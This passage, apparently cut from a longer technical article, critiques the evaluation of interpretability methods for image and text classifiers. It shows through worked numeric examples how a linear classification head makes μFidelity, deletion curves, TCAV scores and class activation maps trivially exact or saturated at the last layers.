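μFidelity shows the gap most clearly. It cannot exceed 1, and at B5 the guaranteed methods score 1 for any weights. For those methods no earlier block could have won, whatever the network had learned, and the best an earlier block could do was tie. The same experiment on a ResNet50 with random weights would also have put B5 first. The average over all eight methods is less rigid, because the gradient, the Sobol index and others can still fall short at B5, but the fixed scores pull it up at that block and nowhere else.

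C-Deletion and C-Insertion have a different problem. The theorem guarantees the best order *for a given dictionary*, and the area under the best curve depends on the dictionary. Suppose that three dictionaries reconstruct the same activation equally well, so that the logit is 5.4 each time and the bias is 0.4:

| Contributions | Best deletion curve | C-Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 5.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.65 |
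| 3, −2, 4 | 5.4, 1.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.40 |
| 30, −29, 4 | 5.4, −24.6, −28.6, 0.4 | −11.85 |

The first dictionary gets the worst score, with one concept contributing the whole logit. The third, which consists mostly of two huge contributions that nearly cancel, gets by far the best. Larger cancelling pairs would lower the score without limit. Different layers have different dictionaries, so a better area at B5 could reflect more faithful importance scores, a different number of concepts, or more cancellation between concepts. *FaCT* (2025), which runs concept deletion on ResNet and DenseNet classifiers, avoids the problem by comparing importance measures only on the same concepts from the same layer.

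Deleting every concept also has a different effect at each depth. In front of a linear head, a vector of zeros leaves exactly the bias. After B3, the zeros still pass through two more blocks with their own biases and nonlinearities, so the output depends on how those blocks transform an input that may be unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues designed a new baseline for pixel deletion by optimising an image until its penultimate activations were close to zero, on the grounds that such an image carries no information for the model. If they are right, zero is a better-motivated baseline at the penultimate layer than at earlier ones, which gives that layer another advantage in a test that deletes concepts by setting them to zero.

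Suppose a researcher explains the logits instead of the penultimate layer, with one concept per class. The concept "lemon" then accounts for the entire lemon logit, so deleting it removes the whole logit in one step, μFidelity is 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. By these metrics, the logits are an even better layer to explain than the penultimate layer, although the explanation is only that the model predicted "lemon" because of its score for "lemon".

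The last layer is still a good practical choice because the contributions there are exact, whereas at earlier layers any importance score is a compromise between different ways of treating interactions. But they are exact because so little of the network remains after it. The contributions don't explain how the layers before the split turned the photograph into a set of concept coefficients.

### The evidence that linearity does not fix

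As further evidence for the last layer, Fel and colleagues graded the dictionaries with five metrics that don't involve the logits. Relative reconstruction error is the length of the part of the activation vector that the dictionary misses, divided by the length of the whole vector. Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. To measure stability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of the images, matched them up and compared their directions. FID is the distance between the distributions of real and reconstructed activations, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the distance from a reconstructed activation to the nearest real one. The results below are for the penultimate layer of the ResNet50, with 16,000 images for each of ten classes. Higher is better for sparsity, and lower is better for the rest.

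| Extraction method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Stability | FID | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs best because no other dictionary of the same size can have a smaller squared error. NMF comes close while being much sparser and more stable, and Fel and colleagues chose it as the best compromise. They then computed the metrics at each block from B2 to B5 and found that the results tended to be best at B5.

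A linear head does not guarantee that a few directions can approximate the layer's activations. That depends on how the network arranges its images, which the linear map afterwards does not affect. This part of the case for the last layer is therefore an empirical result that could have failed.

It is uncertain whether the last layer is a good place to look for concepts. Fel and colleagues note that deep networks cluster the activations of same-class images in the last layer, so that a linear boundary can separate the classes. Clustered activations are easier to reconstruct with a few directions. In the extreme case, where every photograph of a lemon had the same activation, one concept would reconstruct them all perfectly, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about how the network recognizes a lemon. Good reconstruction could therefore mean that the layer has discarded the detail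 the researcher hoped to find.

FID and the OOD score are distances in activation space, so they may also depend on how large the activations are. NMF's OOD score was 1.98 on EfficientNetV2, 0.29 on ResNet50 and 0.15 on MobileNetV2, a thirteenfold range. Activation size could explain this range, and it could also explain differences between layers. Relative reconstruction error and stability ignore overall scale, so they are more suitable for comparing layers.

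### What a perfect score misses

Both theorems hold for every dictionary V, including a random one. For example, a layer with two activations, a = (2, 1), and class weights W = (3, −1) gives a logit of 5 with no bias. If each activation is its own concept, the contributions are 6 and −1. If the axes are rotated so that the concepts are the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the coefficients become 2 and −1, the effective weights become 1 and −3, and the contributions become 2 and 3. Both dictionaries, like any other rotation, reconstruct the activation exactly and give contributions with a μFidelity of 1. Yet the second concept counts against the class in the first dictionary and contributes the most to it in the second.

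The extraction metrics can detect some random dictionaries. The penultimate layer of a ResNet50 has 2,048 activations, so twenty random directions would capture on average about 1% of a vector's squared length, for a reconstruction error of about 0.995. But a full set of 2,048 random directions would reconstruct every vector perfectly, and only measuring sparsity or inspecting the concepts would reveal that the dictionary was random.

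Looking at the concepts did reveal a problem in a related check. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes both CRAFT and the 2023 results, describes running CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights. The three most important concepts for the class "chain saw" were mainly based on the images' colour histograms, which a person can see have little to do with chain saws. μFidelity at the penultimate layer would not have revealed this.

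The metrics also don't measure what the dictionary fails to capture. If the activation is a = uV^T + r, where r is the residual, the classifier's real logit contains an extra term, rW, that belongs to no concept. If this term is 6 in the worked example, the real logit is 11.4 and the unexplained part contributes more to it than any of the three concepts, but μFidelity is still 1. Testing on the real activation instead of the reconstruction doesn't help, because the residual is present before and after each removal and so cancels, as the bias does.

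These residuals are large in practice. Across the three networks, the relative reconstruction errors ranged from 0.54 for PCA on ResNet50 to 0.84 for K-means on MobileNetV2, so the residual was more than half as long as the activation vector. Its effect on the logit also depends on its direction. Even a long residual has no effect if it is at right angles to the class weights, and a short one could have a large effect if it points along them. Reconstruction error measures only the residual's length, and μFidelity doesn't measure the residual at all.

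An algebra mistake in the paper's appendix shows another blind spot. Fel and colleagues derive integrated gradients at the penultimate layer as half of each concept's contribution, when the correct result is the full contribution. Their derivation differentiates through the scaling of u along the path from the baseline, which adds a factor of α, whose average from 0 to 1 is ½. The same factor appears in the thesis and in the paper by Picard and colleagues.

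The mistake doesn't affect the theorems, because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor a correlation. For the same reason, none of the three metrics could have detected it. A completeness check would have, because the halved scores in the worked example (1.5, −1 and 2) add up to 2.5, while removing all three concepts lowers the logit by 5.

### The best order for a logit can be a poor order for a probability

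The theorems do not extend to probabilities, which users are more likely to care about. Suppose that the three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 4 to the target class and 0, 0 and 3.5 to a single rival, and that both classes have a bias of 0.4. Concept 3 might be the texture of citrus peel, which supports "lemon" and "orange" almost equally. (Fel and colleagues found an orange that their network had classified as a lemon because of its peel.)

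| Order of removal | Target logit | Average | Target probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 5.4, 1.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5.4, 2.4, −1.6, 0.4 | 1.65 | 0.82, 0.18, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.40 |

Deleting concept 3 first lowers the target logit by 4 but also lowers the rival logit by 3.5, so the probability falls only from 0.82 to 0.73. Deleting concept 1 first leaves the rival logit unchanged and lowers the probability to 0.18. The order that the theorem guarantees for the logit is therefore the worse of the two for the probability. In this example, the plain gradient gives the better order, so a researcher who measured probabilities would conclude that the gradient was more faithful than integrated gradients.

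This is easy to fix when there are only two classes. The probability then depends on the difference between the two logits, which is also a sum of concept contributions, here 3, −2 and 0.5. Ranking concepts by their contribution to this difference restores the guarantee in a new form, because it gives the lowest probability at every step.

With a third class, the matroid argument fails even though every logit is linear, because softmax makes the concepts interact. Suppose the target's logit is 3 higher than that of each of two rivals, A and B. Removing concept 1 reduces both leads by 2. Removing either concept 2 or concept 3 reduces the lead over A by 2.5 and doesn't change the lead over B. The best single removal is concept 1, which lowers the target's probability from 0.91 to 0.58, compared with 0.60 for either of the others. But the best pair is concepts 2 and 3, which lowers it to 0.12,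 while removing concept 1 and one of the others lowers it only to 0.17. As in the example with the maximum, no removal order is best at both steps.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a C-Deletion curve for probabilities can distinguish between importance methods at the penultimate layer, which the logit curve cannot do. But the differences may not reflect the methods' merit, because which method scores best depends on which other classes are close.

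### How later work used the theorems

Fel's thesis restates both theorems and repeats the claim that the analysis justified using the last layer. It also reports a much harder test of concept explanations, in which the properties of a linear head do not determine the scores. Participants saw a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images without explanations. The utility score was their accuracy relative to that of people who had seen no explanations. On the task of noticing that a husky-versus-wolf classifier was biased, CRAFT scored 1.53 and the best attribution method, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34. On the task of understanding why a classifier confused kit foxes with red foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than with none.

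Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) relied on the theorems in *ConSim*, a study of text classifiers. They split each model at the penultimate layer and, citing the μFidelity theorem, measured concept importance with gradient times input, which they chose from the optimal methods because it is simple and fast. The theorem supports this choice of method within a layer, but it doesn't support how they summarised a concept's importance for a whole class. They took the concept's highest score on any example that the model assigned to that class, while the theorem applies to one example at a time and guarantees nothing about such a maximum.

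They also followed Fel and colleagues' choice of layer, and listed this as a limitation because language models might not behave like vision models in this respect. It is also unclear whether the head is linear. They say they split DistilBERT, a small language model, at the output for the special token that represents the whole text. Common implementations of DistilBERT classifiers put another dense layer and a ReLU between that output and the logits, and the theorem would not cover a split before those layers.

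The main experiment in *ConSim* was another prediction test, with a language model in place of the human participants. GPT-4o-mini received a description of the task, explanations of the classifier and, in most versions, some of the classifier's decisions. It then had to predict the classifier's output on new texts. Poché and colleagues ran the test in 24,560 settings across four datasets and five models, and used the same importance method for every dictionary. Where the head is linear, every dictionary's importance scores would therefore have had a μFidelity of 1.

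Over all settings, NMF was the most useful dictionary, and sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, another way to find directions in the activations. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition came last, below a baseline in which GPT-4o-mini was given no explanation. Explanations made a clear difference only when Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", apparently because GPT-4o-mini otherwise solved the task without using the concepts. The ranking may not hold for human readers, but NMF also ranked first with two Gemini models, and PCA and singular value decomposition again ranked near the bottom.

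## TCAV scores in front of a linear classifier

The concept methods in the previous section find directions in a layer, and a person must then work out what each direction means. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a researcher first picks a concept, such as stripes, and then measures whether the model's output for a class, such as zebra, is sensitive to it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, which underlies much of the later work on concepts. When the layer is directly in front of a linear head, the calculation gives the same result for every image of the class, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

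### From example images to a score

TCAV has four steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and a set of other images, usually random ones, and record the activations of both sets at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images.
3. For each image x of the class, calculate how fast the class's logit g(a) changes as the activation a moves along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(a) · v.
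4. Report the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that a small step along the stripes direction raises the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra photographs. The score uses only the sign of each derivative, although Kim and colleagues noted that one could also use its size. They applied the method to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The results linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras, and a "female" concept to the class "apron".

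### One derivative for every image

With a linear head, g(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is the class's weight vector w at every point, so:

S(x) = w · v

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so either every image has a positive derivative or none does. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) proved this in *E-TCAV* and pointed out that it applies to the average-pooling layer of the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet image classifiers. Replacing the zebra photographs with photographs of teapots would not change the score for the class "zebra".

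The table compares a linear and a nonlinear head on a layer with two activations. The linear head has weights w = (2, −1) for the zebra class. The nonlinear head is g(a) = 2a_1 − 3 max(0, a_2 − 2), whose gradient is (2, 0) when a_2 is below 2 and (2, −3) when it is above. In this example, a_2 is below 2 in seven out of ten zebra photographs.

| Concept | v | w · v | TCAV, linear head | S(x) below and above a_2 = 2 | TCAV, nonlinear head |
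|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | (4, 1) | 7 | 1 | 8 and 5 | 1 |
| Dots | (1, 4) | −2 | 0 | 2 and −10 | 0.7 |
| Grass | (1, 1.9) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 and −3.7 | 0.7 |

The scores for dots and grass depend on the photographs when the head is nonlinear. With the linear head, grass gets the same perfect score as stripes, even though the derivative for grass is one seventieth the size of the derivative for stripes.

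With a linear classifier, w · v has the same sign for every zebra photograph, so the TCAV score for stripes must be 0 or 1. This would be true even if the network's weights were random, so the unanimity behind a score of 1 is not a finding about the photographs. The score itself is still not tautological, because different weights could change a 1 to a 0. But it gives only the sign of w · v, which would be positive half the time for a direction chosen at random.

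This affects how to read a trend across layers. Kim and colleagues plotted scores at successive layers, which in GoogLeNet ran up to the logits, and described scores at later layers as representing "more direct influence on the prediction". They also observed that the link between a race concept and the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output. But as the rest of the network gets closer to linear, the derivatives for different images become more alike, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Some of the strengthening could therefore occur even if the network relied on the concept equally in every layer.

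### What repeated concept vectors can show

Even a set of images with nothing in common gives a concept vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

At a linear head, each repetition gives 0 or 1, so the average is the share of *concept vectors* with a positive w · v. Aslam and colleagues tested whether a necktie concept influenced the class "not blonde" in a hair-colour classifier, using thirty concept vectors from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for TCAV. At the last block of Inception V3, which is followed only by average pooling and the linear head, the mean score was 0.533 and the standard deviation 0.507, exactly what sixteen ones and fourteen zeros give. Within each repetition, the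 sensitivity had the same sign for every photograph, and the sign varied only between repetitions. The mean therefore does not show that about half of the photographs were sensitive to neckties, although a reader who knows the definition of TCAV would read it that way.

The t-test can show that the sign of w · v is stable when the random images change. It cannot show that the effect is large, because grass would pass if its vector were precise enough. Nor can it show that the concept means anything, if every repetition reuses the same concept images. This is easiest to see when v is the mean activation of the concept images minus the mean activation of the random images. At a linear head, this gives:

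w · v = (average logit of the concept images) − (average logit of the random images)

Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photographs, and each of 30 repetitions compares them with 50 new ones. By chance, the average logit of the concept set will be a little too high or too low, and that error is the same in every repetition. If the averages are normally distributed, the number of positive repetitions is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. A t-test at the 5% level is significant when that number is at most 9 or at least 21. These are 20 of the 31 possible values, so the meaningless concept passes about 65% of the time.

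*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a better baseline, the scores of concept vectors built from random images. At a linear head, each of these scores is also zero or one, so comparing the values of w · v directly to see whether the value for stripes is unusually large would be more informative.

Concept vectors can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary set of non-concept examples, as Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept Activation Vectors*. Under the formula above, the score is 1 if striped textures have an average zebra logit of 3 and random photographs have an average of 1. If the researcher instead compares the textures with photographs of horses that average 4, the score for the same network is 0.

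Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) showed in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But in experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivatives are so close to zero that tiny changes in v flip their signs. They recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random images each, because the variance of an average over s runs falls as 1/s.

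With a linear head, w · v is the same for every image, so either all the images are borderline or none are. If w · v converges to a nonzero value as more random images are used, the score becomes completely stable with enough of them. If it converges to zero, the score remains equally likely to be 0 or 1 on each run, which gives a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a score in that range.

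### The penultimate layer as a proxy

Aslam and colleagues use the collapse to save computation. The score at the penultimate layer needs only one dot product, whereas the score at an earlier layer needs a forward and a backward pass for every image of the class. Their method, E-TCAV, uses the penultimate-layer score in place of the scores of the last few layers. They also replace the SVM with SignalCAV, which for two groups of examples is proportional to the difference between their means.

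The proxy is useful only if the layers would have given similar scores. To measure this, Aslam and colleagues checked whether two layers fell on the same side of a threshold, and averaged the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For one concept, the two layers disagree only when the threshold lies between their scores, so the calculation reduces to:

Agreement = 1 − |TCAV at the earlier layer − TCAV at the penultimate layer|

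They averaged this over 50 pairs of class and concept, covering 28 concepts. The four architectures were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception V3 and the language model RoBERTa. The five datasets covered celebrity faces (CelebA), skin lesions, synthetic shapes, ImageNet and toxic comments on Wikipedia. The table shows some of the results, with each network's layers listed from the closest to the output to the farthest.

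| Layer | CelebA, SignalCAV | CelebA, SVM | ImageNet, SignalCAV | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer4.2 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| ResNet-50, layer4.1 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| ResNet-50, layer4.0 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50, layer3.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| ResNet-50, layer3.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.443 |
| DenseNet-121, denselayer16 | 0.200 | 0.515 | 0.975 | 0.898 |

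Aslam and colleagues conclude that layers in the final block agree strongly with the penultimate layer, usually scoring above 0.75. On RoBERTa, SignalCAV gave 1.000 at all five layers tested, while the SVM gave between 0.440 and 0.697.

Some of this agreement follows from algebra. In ResNet-50, only average pooling and the linear head come after layer4.2. Averaging the activations over image positions and subtracting the two means gives the same vector in either order. With SignalCAV, the two layers therefore have identical scores whenever they use the same images, whatever the network has learned. On the synthetic shapes the agreement was 0.955, so the images or some other detail may have differed there. SVMs fitted separately at each layer need not give identical scores, and their agreement was lower.

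The other figures need a baseline. If half of the penultimate scores are 1 and half are 0, independently of the earlier layer, the expected agreement is 0.5 whatever the earlier scores are. The 0.244 figure is below this baseline, although the ImageNet figures come from a single concept, stripes, and a handful of animals. But researchers tend to choose concepts that they expect to matter, so the scores may not be balanced. If 90% of the scores at each layer are 1 and the rest are 0, two unrelated layers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is above 0.75. Matching each concept's score at one layer with a different concept's score at the other would show how much agreement this imbalance alone produces. Aslam and colleagues provide their raw scores, so the check needs no new experiment.

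TCAV scores can saturate on CelebA. For neckties and the class "not blonde", SignalCAV scored 1.000 with a standard deviation of zero at every layer tested in all three image classifiers. When scores are always 0 or 1, agreement only measures how often the signs match. In DenseNet, agreement was 0.200 at the layer nearest the output, which is what one match in five would produce. It was 1.000 at denselayer11, six layers from the output, so agreement does not fall steadily with distance from the output.

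A second baseline would use random image sets as concepts. With SignalCAV, the penultimate score is 1 exactly when the concept images have a higher average logit than the comparison images. At an earlier layer, the derivative along the difference of means approximates the same gap in logits, and should do so more closely the more linear the rest of the network is. So the scores for a meaningless concept could agree across layers about as well as those for a real one. High agreement would then be evidence that the end of the network is nearly linear, but it would not show that the layers represent neckties in the same way.

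The high necktie scores also don't show that the network uses neckties, because they reflect an association between neckties and the logit. Aslam and colleagues took the scores as confirmation that both SignalCAV and the SVM had found the right direction. But fewer than 1% of people with blonde hair in CelebA wear a necktie, so a classifier that used only hair would still give photographs with neckties a higher average logit for "not blonde", and would get a score of 1 at its penultimate layer.

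The case for speed and stability is stronger. On CelebA, E-TCAV reduced running time by 13% to 32%, depending on the network and layer. These savings are modest because building the concept vectors still takes time, but they could add up for someone calculating TCAV scores at every training step. SignalCAV also reduced the average standard deviation between runs, for example from 0.268 to 0.111 on ResNet-50 with skin lesions. Saturation alone can lower this number, but Wenkmann and Garreau also found that the difference of means gives the most stable concept vectors for a given amount of computation.

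Aslam and colleagues sensibly advise using the proxy only for the final block, because agreement tends to fall in earlier layers, and using an SVM for ImageNet. But their working rule covers the last five layers. In ResNet-50, these include layer3.4, where agreement on ImageNet was only 0.443 even with the SVM.

### Disagreement between layers

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, which is almost the opposite of using a proxy. They proved that two concept vectors in different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the function between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly along the concept direction. Real networks are unlikely to have this form, so a concept vector for stripes represents something somewhat different at each layer.

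Nicolson and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested in a ResNet-50. Yet TCAV linked stripes to tigers and leopards at layer4.1 and showed no sensitivity at earlier layers. This fits the low agreement that Aslam and colleagues later found on ImageNet with the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues also measured how consistently the layers' TCAV scores fell on the same side of the random baseline, on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. The average was 0.868 for 16 concepts and six classes on ImageNet, but 14% of the combinations scored 0.5 or less.

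Another response is to make the TCAV scores agree across layers. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, found that at one GoogLeNet layer all the tested concepts, including dots, scored high for "zebra". Their method merges the concept vectors from all layers into one and projects it back into each layer. For dots and zebras, the standard deviation of the scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But the training objective includes the variance of the scores across layers, so a low variance mostly confirms that the training worked and is not evidence that the merged vector is closer to what the network computes.

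### Replacing the hard threshold

Much of the instability comes from counting a derivative of 0.001 as a full vote and −0.001 as none. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace this vote with a smooth one:

α-TCAV = average over the class's images of Φ(α S(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A large α gives ordinary TCAV, and a small one moves every score towards ½. The calibrated version divides each S(x) by τ(x), its standard deviation due to uncertainty in v. Under the paper's assumptions, each vote is then the probability that the image's true derivative is positive.

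This does not make the score depend on the input at a linear head. Every image has the same derivative, w · v, and the same τ, because τ(x) depends on the image only through the gradient. Each image therefore contributes the same value, Φ(w · v / τ), which is also the average.

The smooth score does distinguish between concepts. In the earlier example, suppose the errors in the two components of v are independent, each with variance 0.01. Then τ = √(0.01 × (2² + 1²)) ≈ 0.22. Stripes still score 1 to many decimal places, but grass drops from 1 to Φ(0.45) ≈ 0.67. That figure is the confidence that w · v is positive, not the share of zebras that respond to grass. With 100 times as many example images, τ would shrink to a tenth and grass would score above 0.9999, although its effect on the logit would be just as small.

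Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using a ResNet-18 with a nonlinear head instead of the usual linear one so that the gradients could differ between images. The smooth scores varied less between runs than ordinary TCAV scores and ranked the concepts in almost the same order. These results do not carry over to a linear head, where the gradients have no differences between images to average.

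At a linear head, a score must use more than the logit's gradient to vary between images. The contributions used in the deletion scores at the same layer vary because they include each concept's coefficient in the image. Another option is the derivative of the class's probability. With two classes, its sign is the same for every image, but with three or more it can change. Suppose a step along v raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 3, and leaves the dog logit unchanged. If a photograph has probabilities of 0.6 for zebra and 0.4 for horse, the step lowers the probability of zebra. If the 0.4 is for dog instead, the step raises it.

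## Heatmaps computed at the last convolutional layer

A class activation map divides a logit among spatial positions, whereas concept methods divide it among directions in activation space. Software usually displays the map as a heatmap over the photograph. In many image classifiers, everything after the last feature map is linear, so the division is exact for the cells of that feature map but not for the pixels underneath. Most published faithfulness tests of class activation maps delete pixels, so linearity does not determine their results.

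### How a logit becomes a map

The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids, one per channel. For a 224 × 224 photograph, a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels with 7 × 7 cells each. Let A_f(p) be the activation of channel f in cell p, and N the number of cells. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its mean, and the linear head multiplies the means by the class's weights:

y = b + Σ_f w_f · (1/N) Σ_p A_f(p)

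Adding over channels first gives the same logit as a sum over cells:

y = b + Σ_p M(p), where M(p) = (1/N) Σ_f w_f A_f(p)

M(p) is the share of the logit that comes from cell p. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which displays Σ_f w_f A_f(p), equal to N times M(p). CAM needs one class weight per pooled channel, so it works only for networks that end in global average pooling followed by a single linear layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets.

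Grad-CAM extends the idea to other networks. In place of the class weight it uses the channel's average gradient:

α_f = (1/N) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_f(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU( Σ_f α_f A_f(p) )

With average pooling and a linear head, the gradient is w_f/N in every cell, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM is therefore M(p), the CAM map divided by N. Rescaling the map for display removes the factor of 1/N.

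HiResCAM, introduced by Draelos and Carin (2020) in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiplies the gradient by the activation in each cell and then adds over channels, without averaging the gradient over cells. This is gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, and in these networks it also gives M(p). With a zero baseline, integrated gradients, occlusion of single cells and the Shapley value give M(p) too. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contrasts the Shapley value, which has a theoretical basis, with CAMs, which lack one, but here the map consists of the cells' Shapley values.

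### A map with four cells

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels and a 2 × 2 grid, and the class has weights 3 and −2 and a bias of 0.5. With the activations below, the channel means are 2 and 1, and the logit is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 4.5.

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | CAM value | Share of the logit | Logit with the cell set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1.5 |
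| Top right | 0 | 4 | −8 | −2 | 6.5 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Zeroing a cell changes the logit by exactly that cell's share. If a researcher zeroed cells and tracked the logit, the map would therefore get the best possible deletion curve and a μFidelity of 1 for any weights and any photograph.

Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the top right cell to 0, which lowers μFidelity over all pairs of cells from 1 to 0.95. The deletion order stays the same in this example, but two negative cells would tie at 0, and the deletion curve would depend on which was deleted first.

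### Networks without average pooling

Some networks give the linear head every cell separately, with its own weight w_f(p) for each channel. The logit is still a sum over cells:

y = b + Σ_p Σ_f w_f(p) A_f(p)

HiResCAM multiplies each cell's activations by their weights and sums the products over channels. Draelos and Carin prove that for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee because it averages the weights over the grid. For a single channel with activations 1, 4, 2 and 1 and weights 4, 0, 1 and −1, HiResCAM gives 4, 0, 2 and −1. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives 1, 4, 2 and 1, and its brightest cell has no effect on the class score because that cell's weight is 0.

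To measure the difference between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling, because with average pooling the two methods would have produced the same maps. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of labelled object, and calculated the distance between each map and "the locations the model used". HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class in both networks. This score is tautological because the reference map is the same sum that HiResCAM computes, as Draelos and Carin acknowledge. Grad-CAM's average distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. These distances are informative because they would have been 0 if training had given every cell the same weights.

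Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can establish that an explanation method is faithful, because no independent record exists of the locations a model used. Their proof settles this for the step it covers, the last matrix multiplication. Judging the maps by appearance would have favored Grad-CAM instead. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be more focused on the named object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly more on both networks.

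The guarantee no longer holds when more than one layer follows the map. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a version of VGG16, an image classifier with three dense layers at the end. They fixed all the weights from the bottom 9 of the last feature map's 14 rows at zero. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted parts of the image that could not affect the output. HiResCAM assigns zero to the disconnected cells because their gradient is zero.

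### Why the exactness stops at the cells

In the same experiment, the nine disconnected rows made up 64% of the feature map, but only the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the network's output, because cells in the top five rows also responded to pixels far below them. Each convolution combines information from neighbouring cells, so after many layers one cell depends on a wide area of the image. In a ResNet50 that area is larger than the 224 × 224 photograph, although pixels near the area's centre usually matter most.

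Blanking the pixels under a cell is therefore a different operation from zeroing the cell. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 5, 4 and 1, and the feature map has two cells that detect a fall in brightness from one pixel to the next:

cell 1 = max(0, pixel 1 − pixel 2) = 1

cell 2 = max(0, pixel 2 − pixel 3) = 3

With a class weight of 2 and no bias, average pooling gives a logit of 4, to which the cells contribute 1 and 3. Zeroing cell 2 lowers the logit to 1, as the map predicts. But setting pixel 2 to zero lowers cell 2 to 0 and raises cell 1 to 5, so the logit rises to 5. The map is correct for the last layer but gets the direction of the pixel's effect wrong.

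Enlarging the map for display adds a second problem, because interpolation spreads 49 numbers over about 50,000 pixels, and the ranking of pixels within one cell reflects only the values of neighbouring cells. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the step from map to pixels "a huge leap of trust", but adds that convolutional networks keep enough information about position for the map and the pixels to correspond roughly.

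How rough the heatmap is depends on the size of the object. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combined maps from several layers and checked how often the brightest point fell on the target. Combining layers raised this rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. From a geometric argument, they expected the benefit to fade once a target covers more than about four cells. They also prove that Grad-CAM's averaging loses information unless the gradient is the same everywhere on the map. In networks that apply average pooling to the last layer, the gradient there is already uniform, so finer detail has to come from earlier layers, where no exact map exists. Choosing a layer for heatmaps therefore involves the same trade-off as it does for concept methods.

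### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, but apply gradient times input and integrated gradients to the pixels. Grad-CAM therefore explains only the classification head, while the other two explain the whole network. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) applied eleven attribution methods to the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG11 and ResNet18 to see how much this difference affects comparisons.

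They placed four ImageNet photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and explained the class of one of them. All the photographs were ones that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. The score was the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter of the grid:

L = (positive attribution in the correct quarter) / (all positive attribution)

A uniform map scores 0.25. Each method produced 2,000 maps in each of three settings:

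- In GridPG, the network processes the whole grid, so any photograph can influence any class.
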